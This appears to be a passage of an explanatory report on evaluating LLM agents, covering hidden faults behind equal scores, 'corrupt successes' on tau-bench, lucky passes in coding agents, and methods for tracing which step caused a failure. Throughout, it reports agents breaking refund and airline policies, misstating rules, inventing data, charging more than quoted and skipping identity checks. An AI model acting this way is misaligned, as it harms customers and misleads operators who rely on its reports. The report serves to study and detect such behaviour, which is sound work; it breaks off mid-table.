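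### Different faults behind equal scores

Agents with the same score can also fail for different reasons. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined 900 benchmark traces by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. One task was to copy seven specified lines from a long text file. Granite 4 Small and Llama 4 Maverick each succeeded in 24 of 30 runs.

All six of Granite's failures happened because it read one large block of text and tried to find the right lines without line numbers. Maverick sometimes did this too, but in other runs it got stuck repeating itself or wrote program code without running it. In one run it filled the answer with invented text such as "Line 5 content". A third model, DeepSeek V3.1, read large blocks successfully once it had switched on line numbers, so they would probably solve Granite's problem, but they would not stop an agent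 from handing in invented text.

On a database task, Granite and Maverick each scored 19 out of 30 and DeepSeek scored 20. Irrelevant tables sometimes led all three models to multiply the order amount by a product price, although the order amount was already the revenue. This error explained all ten of DeepSeek's failures. In four of its 11 failures, Granite gave up after wrongly concluding that a table was missing. Maverick sometimes failed by writing "null" instead of 0 when there was no revenue, which Roig partly blames on the task's instructions.

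These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Roig also formed the categories while reading, so the number of distinct faults depends on how finely one divides them. But anyone fixing the agent needs to know how the faults differ, and the scores don't show this.

### When every tool call works

Measuring single steps does not solve the problem. In nine of the 15 failures that Ajenifujah and colleagues traced in their tests on factory welds, the agent had loaded all eight cycles before taking any readings. The software kept only the last cycle loaded, so every reading described that one. A tool error rate would not have revealed this, because each tool carried out its call correctly but the calls were in the wrong order. When the researchers later limited GPT-4.1 to one tool call at a time, it answered all 60 questions correctly, up from 25.

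Another model, o4-mini, answered 17 of 18 questions correctly in the main test, while GPT-4.1 answered only 7 correctly. But in a larger test with reworded questions, o4-mini invented arguments 87 times for a tool that takes none. Such calls return errors, so a tool error rate would have drawn attention to o4-mini and not to GPT-4.1.

Models with similar tool error rates can differ widely in how many tasks they solve. In Li and colleagues' results, dividing the average number of tool errors by the average number of tool calls gives about 18% for GPT-5.4, o3-pro and MiniMax-M2.5, but these models solved 65%, 19% and 0.2% of the tasks, respectively.

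Signs that an agent has finished its work are not much more reliable. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed the records and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result was also free of errors. The benchmark could detect the failures because it compared the final records with the correct ones.

Tool errors are still worth recording. On average across models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. The share is high partly because the researchers checked for this category first. An error rate does not measure whether the agent recovered, which is what matters.

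### What averages are good for

Operators still need averages to find out how common a problem is and whether it is getting worse. An alarming transcript might be the only one of its kind or one of thousands. If the refund tool's failure rate rises from 10% to 15% the day after a software update, the shop knows where to look before anyone reads a transcript. Google Cloud recommends its dashboard for tasks such as spotting trends and isolating tool failures.

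To recognise a real change, an operator has to know how much the average varies by chance. In eight rounds of 30 runs on one of Roig's database tasks, DeepSeek succeeded between 12 and 20 times per round. If the true success rate stayed at 53%, chance alone would typically produce about that much variation. A drop from 20 successes to 12 would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had got worse.

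The number of tries can also make an average seem more precise than it is. If an agent attempts M tasks N times each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of its average success rate, as an estimate for all tasks of that kind, as:

(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single try within a task. More tries per task reduce only the second term, because they add no information about other tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 tries each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points, whereas treating the 400 tries as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. For the same reason, 10,000 tool calls from 50 conversations are weaker evidence of a change than 10,000 calls from 5,000 conversations.

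Averages can also show whether a fix works. On the database task with eight rounds, Roig found that DeepSeek sometimes replaced a company missing from the data with one that had a similar name. An easier version of the task tells the agent to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if a company is missing. With these instructions, DeepSeek's average rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. Reading the traces was enough to find the error, but measuring how much the instructions helped took many runs.

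## How are broken rules found in tasks that succeeded?

The shop's records list the forbidden refund as a success, so staff who read only failed conversations would miss it. Researchers call it a corrupt success when an agent completes the task but breaks a rule or misinforms the user on the way. Most measurements of corrupt success come from τ-bench (tau-bench) and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for customer-service agents.

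### What an outcome check catches and misses

Outcome-only scoring judges a run by its final state and ignores how the agent got there. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test agents in a simulated airline and online shop. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while a language model plays the customer. The researchers wrote the customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one correct final database. A run scores 1 if its final database matches that one exactly and the agent's messages contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise.

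In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one of these is possible, will take whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64, the savings from the two options. A program can check this instantly, however the agent words its messages. But Yao and colleagues concede that passing does not guarantee a proper success. An agent might issue the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still pass.

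*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, such as one that switches off airplane mode on a phone. It also adds more ways to define success. A task can check whether certain tools were called, whether the final state meets a condition (such as a working connection), or whether a statement about the conversation is true (such as that the agent diagnosed the cause). Each task uses only some of these criteria, and the telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state. Coding agents are also commonly scored only on outcomes. On Terminal-Bench, which *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses, a run passes only if the final state of the computer passes a set of tests.

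An outcome check catches many broken rules, including the forbidden refund if a tester has recorded the correct result. But if the customer had never opened the packet and the shop's rules allowed a refund, the agent could fetch the wrong rules in call 3 and still pay a refund that happened to be correct. The accounts would match, so the run would pass. An outcome check also misses skipped confirmations and false statements to the customer, unless someone has written a criterion for them.

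A company with a live agent has no such recorded result to compare with, and its tools may not detect broken rules either. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy in τ²-bench contains two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, on the benchmark's airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. An airline without a correct database for comparison might have counted many of these failures as successes.

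### Four checks on what the agent did and said

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which sorts the agent's actions into three kinds. A read retrieves information, a write changes something, and a communication is a message to the user. At the shop, the agent's lookups are reads, the refund is a write, and its replies and the confirmation are communications.

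The method then compares these actions with each other, with the policy and with what the tools returned. Suppose the shop's agent wrote to the customer, "You can return these headphones within 30 days, so I have refunded €60." In the table, R, W and C are the agent's reads, writes and communications at each step. P is the policy, and S is everything the tools have returned up to that step. Each check gives 1 if its condition holds at every step and 0 otherwise.

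| Check | Condition at every step | Meaning | The shop's refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | R, W and C satisfy P | The agent did only what the rules allow | 0: the rules forbid a refund for opened hygiene goods |
| Policy faithfulness | Policy claims in C ⊆ P | What the agent told the user about the rules is in the rules | 0: the 30-day rule does not cover these headphones |
| Execution consistency | Action claims in C ↔ (R, W) | The agent did what it claimed, and reported what it did | 1: call 5 paid the refund |
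| Data faithfulness | Data in C ⊆ S | The facts and figures in the messages came from the tools | 1: the order record shows €60 |

One of the two policy checks looks for forbidden actions, and the other looks for false statements. If an agent wrongly tells a customer "we never refund headphones" and pays nothing, it has made no forbidden payment, but the customer may give up on money they are owed.

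Cao and colleagues add two checks on how well the agent served the user: whether it respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. They then multiply the benchmark's own score U by all six:

U′ = U × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × user's wishes × questions answered

A single 0 makes the product 0, so the refund would no longer count as a success. The researchers call this gating, and it prevents a good result on one check from making up for a violation on another.

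The checks depend on the judge having the right version of P. If the judge had only the rules the shop's agent had fetched, it would score the refund 1 on both policy checks.

### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks, with four tries per task. GPT-4.1 played the customers, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded and the share of tasks completed in all four tries, before and after gating. The corrupt share is the share of reported successes that failed at least one check.

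| | Successful runs | After gating | Corrupt share | All four tries | After gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

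A shop that chose between Kimi and Mistral by success rate would pick Mistral, but Kimi had more clean successes. The models also went wrong in different ways. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes:

- GPT-5's most common fault was breaking the policy (35% of its violations), followed by misstating it (30%). One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but then handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed.
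- Kimi mostly misstated the policy (48%) or broke it (30%). It also told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when the tool had returned 11 pm. The booking itself was correct.
- Mistral's largest category was false data (28%), and misstated policy was close behind (26%). In one run it quoted $69 for an upgrade, the customer agreed, and the agent then charged $209. The task called for that upgrade, so the final database was exactly right.

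A customer could lose money in each of these cases, but the range of 27% to 78% also includes much milder violations. For example, the judge faulted Kimi for telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be changed, because it did not mention that a cabin upgrade is possible. Gating treats all violations alike, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are not estimates for current agents.

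The judge was usually right when it reported a violation. The manual review of the 131 airline runs confirmed between 94% and 95% of each model's cases. In a separate sample of 150 reported errors, 89% were correct. These reviews cover only violations that the judge reported, so they don't show how many it missed. The judge was also given the correct answer to each task. A monitor of live conversations wouldn't have those answers and might be wrong more often.

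Even some of the confirmed cases are debatable. In the upgrade case, Cao and colleagues say the Mistral agent invented an original price of $131, since the customer had paid $161. But the new price was $340 and the system charged $209, which is $131 less, so the booking software seems to have used the same original price as the agent. The run is still a corrupt success because the agent had no right to charge three times the agreed amount, but it has one fewer fault.

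### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

Procedure-Aware Evaluation asks the same questions of every agent. AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present in *Willful Disobedience*, instead builds a checklist from the instructions of the agent it is checking. A language model reads the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the descriptions of the tools. It extracts only rules that the text states explicitly, in four groups:

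- rules for the agent's messages, such as a ban on subjective comments;
- rules for the order and combination of steps, such as verifying identity before changing an account;
- forbidden sequences, stored as pairs of tools that must not follow one another, with the reason;
- rules for the arguments of tool calls, such as their type and permitted range.

AgentPex also uses the user's task to predict a plan, meaning the tool calls the task should need, and a final state. Model judges then compare the transcript with all of this and give seven scores from 0 to 100. One score covers whether the agent took the values in its tool calls from the conversation or made them up. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't be higher than the lowest score on a critical check. The checks on the agent's messages and on the plan are always critical.

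Sharma and colleagues demonstrate this with an airline task in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the agent. A customer, Sophia, suspects that she has booked several flights for the same day. The agent looks up her account, reads all seven reservations and finds overlaps on 17 and 22 May. Sophia asks it to cancel two reservations. It does so, tells her when to expect the refunds and adds that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The database is correct, and the run gets the benchmark's perfect score of 1.

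AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100 for three reasons. The agent broke the airline's instructions by making four subjective or overly polite remarks, and by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message four times. It also did not look up the reservations again after cancelling them. This check is sensible because a tool can fail without an error message, but the requirement came from a plan that a model had predicted for the task. The agent never saw that plan, so the omission can hardly be called disobedience.

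The full test covered 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all older than the models Cao and colleagues tested. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude runs that had a perfect benchmark score.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the violations were of one harmless-looking kind. Of Claude's 723 violations, 449 were messages that contained both text and a tool call. Sharma and colleagues report a spread across 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If that count covers only these combined messages, at most 12 runs had none, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs contained one. The 83% would then be almost entirely due to this one behavior in Claude. GPT-4.1 did the same thing 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

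Other violations were rare but matter more. In seven instances, o4-mini changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity. In 11 instances, Claude added amounts without using the required calculator. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, but others done this way might not be. A count of runs with "at least one violation" gives a missed identity check the same weight as a friendly remark.

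AgentPex can also count one mistake twice. The rule against combining text with a tool call concerns both messages and the order of steps, so the model may put it in both groups. A single message that breaks the rule then lowers two scores.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 violations and ten extracted rules by hand, all from the telecom tasks. All 13 violations were real. Nine of the rules fully matched the instructions, and the tenth left out a condition. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

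AgentPex would probably clear the shop's refund. It takes its rules from the system prompt and the tool descriptions, but the shop keeps its refund rules in documents that the agent fetches. The checklist would include the rule about opened hygiene goods only if the shop had copied it into the agent's instructions. The agent followed a sensible plan, and the order number and the amount in call 5 were correct.

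### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers who check rules with ordinary code get very different numbers, partly because they check different rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) encoded parts of the τ²-bench policies as a program and applied it to runs by an agent built on Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google. In the airline tasks, 66% of the calls that changed the database broke at least one encoded rule. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the 66% figure assumes that each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has listed together, the figure is 37%. Testing can't show which reading is right, so the policy's author would have to decide.

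Most of these broken rules were in failed runs. A follow-up paper, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), reports that 17 of 98 successful airline runs by the Gemma agent (17%) broke an encoded rule. In another set of runs, collected for training, only 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) did. Yu's explanation is that a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails the outcome check.

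This largely explains why the shares are much lower than the 27% to 78% that Cao and colleagues found. Yu's program checks the calls that change the database, where the outcome check is already strong. Many of the faults in Procedure-Aware Evaluation are false statements, which don't change the database. A company that wants to find corrupt successes should therefore put much of its effort into checking what the agent told customers. It should also check the database changes, because without a correct database to compare against, it would count many forbidden changes as successes too.

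Newer models still break rules. *Soteria* (2026) counts 29 violations across 50 airline tasks by GPT-5.4-mini. In one run that received full marks, the agent cancelled two reservations without checking whether the customer had already flown. Reddy and colleagues put four checks between GPT-5.2 and the airline's tools, each of which could block a forbidden change. The checks fired in 43 of 250 runs, though some of these may have been false alarms. When the researchers audited the checks on GPT-4o-mini, the one for cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, but another was right only 5% of the time, so rules written in code need testing too.

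Most tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) could be completed within the rules, but the models often failed to do so. The paper tests eight models, with up to 32 runs on each of 644 tasks. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a forbidden call. In another 35 tasks (5%), some runs succeeded, but all of those made a forbidden call. Averaged over tasks, only 34% of runs succeeded without a forbidden call. The other 66% include failed runs as well as runs that succeeded but made a forbidden call.

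### When the benchmark is at fault

The test itself can also cause a recorded violation. In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent correctly refused and offered to book a new flight instead. The customer accepted, but the simulator put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as her "yes". The conversation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the judge recorded a promise without an action.

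The benchmark gave this run full marks for the wrong reason. The final database it counted as correct contained no new booking, so the agent would have failed if it had kept its promise. Cao and colleagues blame the benchmark for this, although they also fault the agent for trying to transfer the customer against her wishes. But they are inconsistent, because in one of Mistral's runs the customer's final "yes" also came with the end marker, and they count the missing change among the agent's faults.

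Simulated customers make other mistakes too. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator made errors in 40% of conversations in the older retail tasks, and critical errors in 12%. Their telecom simulator made errors in only 16% of conversations, and critical errors in 6%, because its tools limit what the customer can do.

Researchers may also disagree with a benchmark's designers about what its policy allows. In the run from *Soteria* with the two cancellations, the agent upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. *Soteria* counts this as a forbidden workaround. But the final database matched the correct one, so the benchmark's own solution apparently includes the same upgrade. In another airline task, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the official solution upgrades a basic economy ticket to change its flights.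 The designers seem to regard such upgrades as legitimate.

Some faults are hard to spot because the reference answer and the check share them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors in tests of policy-based decisions. If both come from the same misreading of a rule, the check agrees with the reference answer, and an agent that follows the policy correctly loses marks.

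### Lucky passes in coding

Coding agents can reach the right result through a poor process without breaking any rule. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a lucky pass. The agent may undo its own progress, retry failed edits blindly or submit a change without testing it. The study covered agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, working on real bug reports from open-source projects.

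They had no written policy to check against, so they built a reference from successful runs. For each task, they merged at least five of these into a branching map of known good solutions and labelled every step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. They then scored each new run on how much of the map it covered and how sensibly it moved from exploring to implementing to verifying. The map never included the run they were scoring.

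Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47 out of 100, which counted as lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Ranking the eight models by this score instead of by success rate moved some of them by up to five places.

The 10.7% depends heavily on the threshold of 47. The researchers took it from a pilot study, where it best separated successful from failed runs on a related score. Nobody had established that runs below it were lucky in the everyday sense. Seven annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels for single steps, but this does not validate the threshold. A solution that nobody else found could also score badly because it is missing from the map.

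It matters to an operator whether an agent succeeded by luck. Trial and error may be fine when an agent edits files in a test folder, but not when each attempt sends a payment. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a related problem in which large models gave correct answers without taking the required steps, apparently because they relied on memory, which stops working when the facts change.

### Using these checks on live conversations

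All of these results come from tests with simulated customers or prepared coding tasks, so the rate of corrupt successes at a working shop or airline could be higher or lower. Live conversations lack the simulator's errors but include requests that no benchmark designer thought of.

The methods can run on live transcripts with some changes. A judge for Procedure-Aware Evaluation would have to work without the correct answer. AgentPex already works without it, but derives its plan from a description of the user's task, which a company would have to piece together from the customer's messages.

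Each AgentPex run took about nine model queries and 139 seconds and cost about two cents, so checking 10,000 conversations would cost about $190. At that price, a team could check every conversation that closed as resolved instead of a small sample.

Scoring the agent's messages would not replace checks on the outcome. When Sharma and colleagues tested how well this score predicted failed runs, the predictions rated 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold of 65 points, the score flagged only 48% of the failed runs. A transcript often doesn't show that the database is wrong, so the shop would still have to compare its payments with its orders.

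The larger burden is on the staff's time. If four in five successful conversations contain a violation, as in Claude's runs, 10,000 successful conversations would produce about 8,000 reports, most of them about message format. Sharma and colleagues expect people to stop paying attention when they get that many reports, and recommend sorting violations by severity and merging duplicates. The shop could send any forbidden payment or skipped identity check to a person straight away, and just keep a count of friendly remarks.

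## How is the step that caused a failure found?

After a check flags the shop's forbidden refund, someone has to find the step where the agent went wrong. Call 5 broke the rule, but blocking that payment would not stop the agent from reading the wrong rules for the next customer. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding which agent and which step caused a failure. It starts from a run already known to have failed, so the shop would still need a check to catch the refund. The scores researchers report for it come from benchmarks, not live use.

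### The decisive error step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that later papers have largely adopted. They write a run as

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the situation in which the agent took it. Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. If the changed run, τ^(t), succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. A run can contain several of these, and the decisive error step is the earliest:

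t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

In the shop example, only the seven tool calls count as steps, and the run counts as failed because the shop paid out €60 it should have kept. If call 3 had fetched the rules for hygiene goods, the agent would presumably have read them and refused. Replacing call 5 with a refusal would also have saved the money. Both calls are decisive errors, and call 3 is the decisive error step because it came first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this step from the one where the bad outcome becomes observable, which here is the payment.

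Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would put the blame on harmless slips. Suppose the agent had first opened the wrong order, noticed, and opened the right one before fetching the wrong rules. Correcting the first lookup and every later step would make the run succeed, so the harmless lookup would count as the decisive error. It makes more sense to let later steps change only in response to the correction, which is how more recent papers phrase it.

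Two scores follow from the definition. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names exactly the right step. If the shop had a separate refund agent, a method that blamed the service agent for call 2 would be right about the agent and wrong about the step. With a single agent, as in the original example, agent accuracy doesn't help because there is only one agent to name.

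### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from 184 transcripts of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. In 126 of the transcripts, an algorithm assembled the team for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. They average about 52 steps, and the longest has 130. Papers usually report the two groups separately, as "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted".

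Three experts divided up the transcripts. For each one, they named the agent and step they thought caused the failure, gave a reason, and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the 15% to 30% of labels they were unsure about until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per transcript. The procedure did not include rerunning a transcript with the step corrected, so a label records what the experts thought would have happened if it had been. A label may be wrong, and more than one step may qualify.

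### Three baselines on the shop's refund

The same paper tested three simple ways to use a model judge. Suppose the shop tries them on the refund and tells the judge that the customer should have received no money.

In the **all-at-once** method, the judge reads the customer's request and the whole transcript, then names a step. It would quickly find that call 5 paid a refund. To trace the refund back to call 3, it would have to recognize that opened in-ear headphones don't belong under the electronics rules. The transcript contains only those rules, so the judge would need to have the shop's product classes or guess.

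**Step by step.** The judge gets one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. Calls 1 and 2 pass. By call 3 the judge has the customer's message about the opened packet, so it may flag the wrong product class and stop there, which is the right answer. If it doesn't, it passes call 4 and stops at call 5. The judge can't check later steps to see whether an oddity mattered, so if it flagged how the agent identified the customer in call 1, the search would end there.

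In **binary search**, the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. If the halves are calls 1–4 and calls 5–7, the payment is in the second half, and a judge that picks that half can no longer find the mistake in call 3. A judge that picks the first half next chooses between calls 1–2 and 3–4, and then between calls 3 and 4. It reaches call 3 in three decisions, but makes the last two without seeing the payment.

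Zhang and colleagues' scores with GPT-4o as the judge are now mostly of historical interest. This table shows the results when the judge had the correct answer to each question.

| | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
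| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent that caused the failure, but on the short transcripts it found the step less often than random choice. Reading step by step was best for finding the step. On the hand-crafted transcripts, though, it found the step in only 7.0%, or about four, and used about five times as many tokens as reading everything at once. Without the correct answer, which a live monitor wouldn't have either, step-by-step reading's accuracy in finding the step on the short transcripts fell from 25.5% to 15.3%.

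The baselines were more useful for finding patterns. On the hand-crafted transcripts, all three blamed the web-browsing agent most often, as the experts did. A developer could have used this to decide which agent to improve first, even though most of the verdicts on individual steps were wrong.

### Later benchmarks

Labelling by hand is slow, so Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, uses artificial failures. Each comes from putting one error into a run, so the decisive step is known without asking experts. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the dataset contains 12,326 transcripts with text, images and video, based on tasks from 26 other benchmarks.

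The inserted errors can be easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a classifier that sees only the reasoning from one step at a time. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, it picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, no reasoning followed the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right in 99.7% of runs. GPT-4.1, working from the transcript, found the faulty step in 58.8% of that system's runs. A high score on Who&When Pro may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find natural errors.

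Other new benchmarks use natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has 1,140, averaging 156 steps each. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides fuller records of each run, including the context the agent saw at every step.

### Checking constraints at every step

*AgentRx* (2026) checks a transcript against a list of constraints. Each constraint has a trigger, such as a call to a particular tool, and a test, which is either a short Python function or a question for a model. Constraints can cover the form of a tool call, the order of steps or the source of information. In the shop example, a constraint could apply whenever the agent fetches refund rules and check that the product class in the argument matches the class of the item ordered. Call 3 would fail this test if someone had thought to include it and the order record contained the class.

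A broken constraint may not have caused the failure, so AgentRx passes the violations to a judge, which picks the decisive one. AgentRx comes with its own test set of 115 failed transcripts, according to *CockpitHAT* (2026). When the developers of a rival method reran AgentRx on Who&When, it found the right step in 36% to 40% of transcripts, depending on the model.

### Following an error back through the transcript

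Other methods try to distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that only passed it on. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in several stages:

- A model works out how the task should go, using the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, because these may look sensible once one accepts the original error.
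- It summarises the transcript in blocks and picks out steps that conflict with the expected course or with their own results.
- It labels the links between suspicious steps. One step may build on another, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it or introduce a new error. A step may also lead nowhere.
- It keeps at most three candidates and asks of each whether it introduced the error and whether correcting it would lead to the right outcome. The earliest that passes wins.
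- It compares the winner with the two steps on either side.

In the shop's transcript, calls 3 and 5 would both look suspicious, because the agent would be expected to look up the hygiene rules and refuse. The payment builds on the rules the agent fetched, so FALAT would trace it back to call 3. FALAT doesn't rerun the agent with the correction, so the test in the fourth stage is only the model's assessment.

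*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also looks for links, but maps them across the whole transcript before selecting suspicious steps. Some links follow from the format, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model finds the others by identifying which earlier information each step used. DeFA then selects the suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and gives the resulting map to a judge.

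Deng and colleagues show this with a question about how many films appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another used it at step 16 to compare the rankings, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of the rankings, and included the film below it instead. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause, because the map linked the wrong answer to the comparison and the judge could check the comparison against the table.

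When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same candidate steps but hid the links in the map of how errors spread, step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In 17% of transcripts, the judge could not have chosen the labelled step because it was not among the candidates.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) introduced a method in November that finds most links between steps without a model. It works backwards from the final result, looking for handovers between agents and for distinctive numbers or phrases that appear in more than one step. A model then receives the linked steps in detail, along with a brief outline of the whole run, and picks the step that caused the failure in a single query. The method uses about 7,000 tokens per Who&When transcript, while some rival methods need more than 100,000.

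### Training a model to find the step

*AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model specifically for attribution. To create training examples, it corrects steps in failed runs until the run succeeds. It also inserts an error into successful runs and keeps the ones that then fail. The shop could insert an error into a successful conversation by swapping the product class in the rules lookup, then check whether the agent pays a wrong refund. AgenTracer collected more than 2,000 examples and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Rafi and colleagues list the model's step accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% on algorithm-generated transcripts and 20.7% on hand-crafted ones.

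The audit of Who&When Pro suggests a risk in this approach, because a model trained on inserted errors may learn traits that natural errors don't share. A newer method, *RecordRoute* (2026), learns to rank the entries of a transcript by features of their words and characters, without generating text. It is trained partly on inserted errors, but its tests include natural failures.

### Scoring steps by how much they help

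A model's general training may already contain clues about which actions are good. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of it, called the reference model. The training maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from the reference. Under this objective, the best possible model chooses action a in situation s with probability

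π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s,a) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A is the advantage, which measures how much more reward the action can be expected to bring than the trained model's typical action in that situation. Taking logarithms gives

A(s,a) = β · log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

A negative value means that training made the action less likely, so the expected reward drops when the agent takes it. Suppose the trained model gives call 3 a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.4. The value for call 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.4, which is about −1.4. If the two models give call 4 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, its value is about +0.2, so call 3 is more suspicious. In practice, the method computes a value for every token and adds up or averages these values within a step.

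On Who&When, Oh and colleagues report step accuracy close to that of a method trained for the task. But the equation is exact only for a perfectly trained model, and the method needs both versions of a model, which most companies don't release. The training also didn't cover this shop's product classes, so looking up headphones under electronics might get a good score.

### Learning from failed runs without step labels

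Companies can often tell automatically that a run failed, but finding the responsible step takes an expert. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs in which the responsible step hasn't been marked.

An open-weight model reading a transcript represents each step internally as a long list of numbers. SOAP collects these lists from a set of failed runs and finds the main patterns in them. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so most of the patterns describe ordinary behaviour. A step gets a high error score if it fits a chosen group of these patterns badly.

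The worst-looking step may only be a consequence of the real mistake, so SOAP then passes some of the blame back:

final score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights depend on how strongly the model attends to the earlier step while it reads the later ones, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much blame moves back to the earlier step. In the shop example, if call 5 looked worst, call 3 would receive part of call 5's score because the payment relied on the rules.

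SOAP needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used 20% of the labelled transcripts to choose its settings, including γ and the group of patterns. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead learns only from successful runs, but in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison it found the step that caused the failure in 17% of algorithm-generated and 10% of hand-crafted transcripts.

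### The best scores of 2026

FALAT's best scores, from June, were 46.0% on algorithm-generated transcripts and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. Papers from October and November report higher scores on both. The table shows step accuracy.

| Method | Date | Model | Benchmark | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | June | MiniMax 2.5 | Who&When, all 184 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
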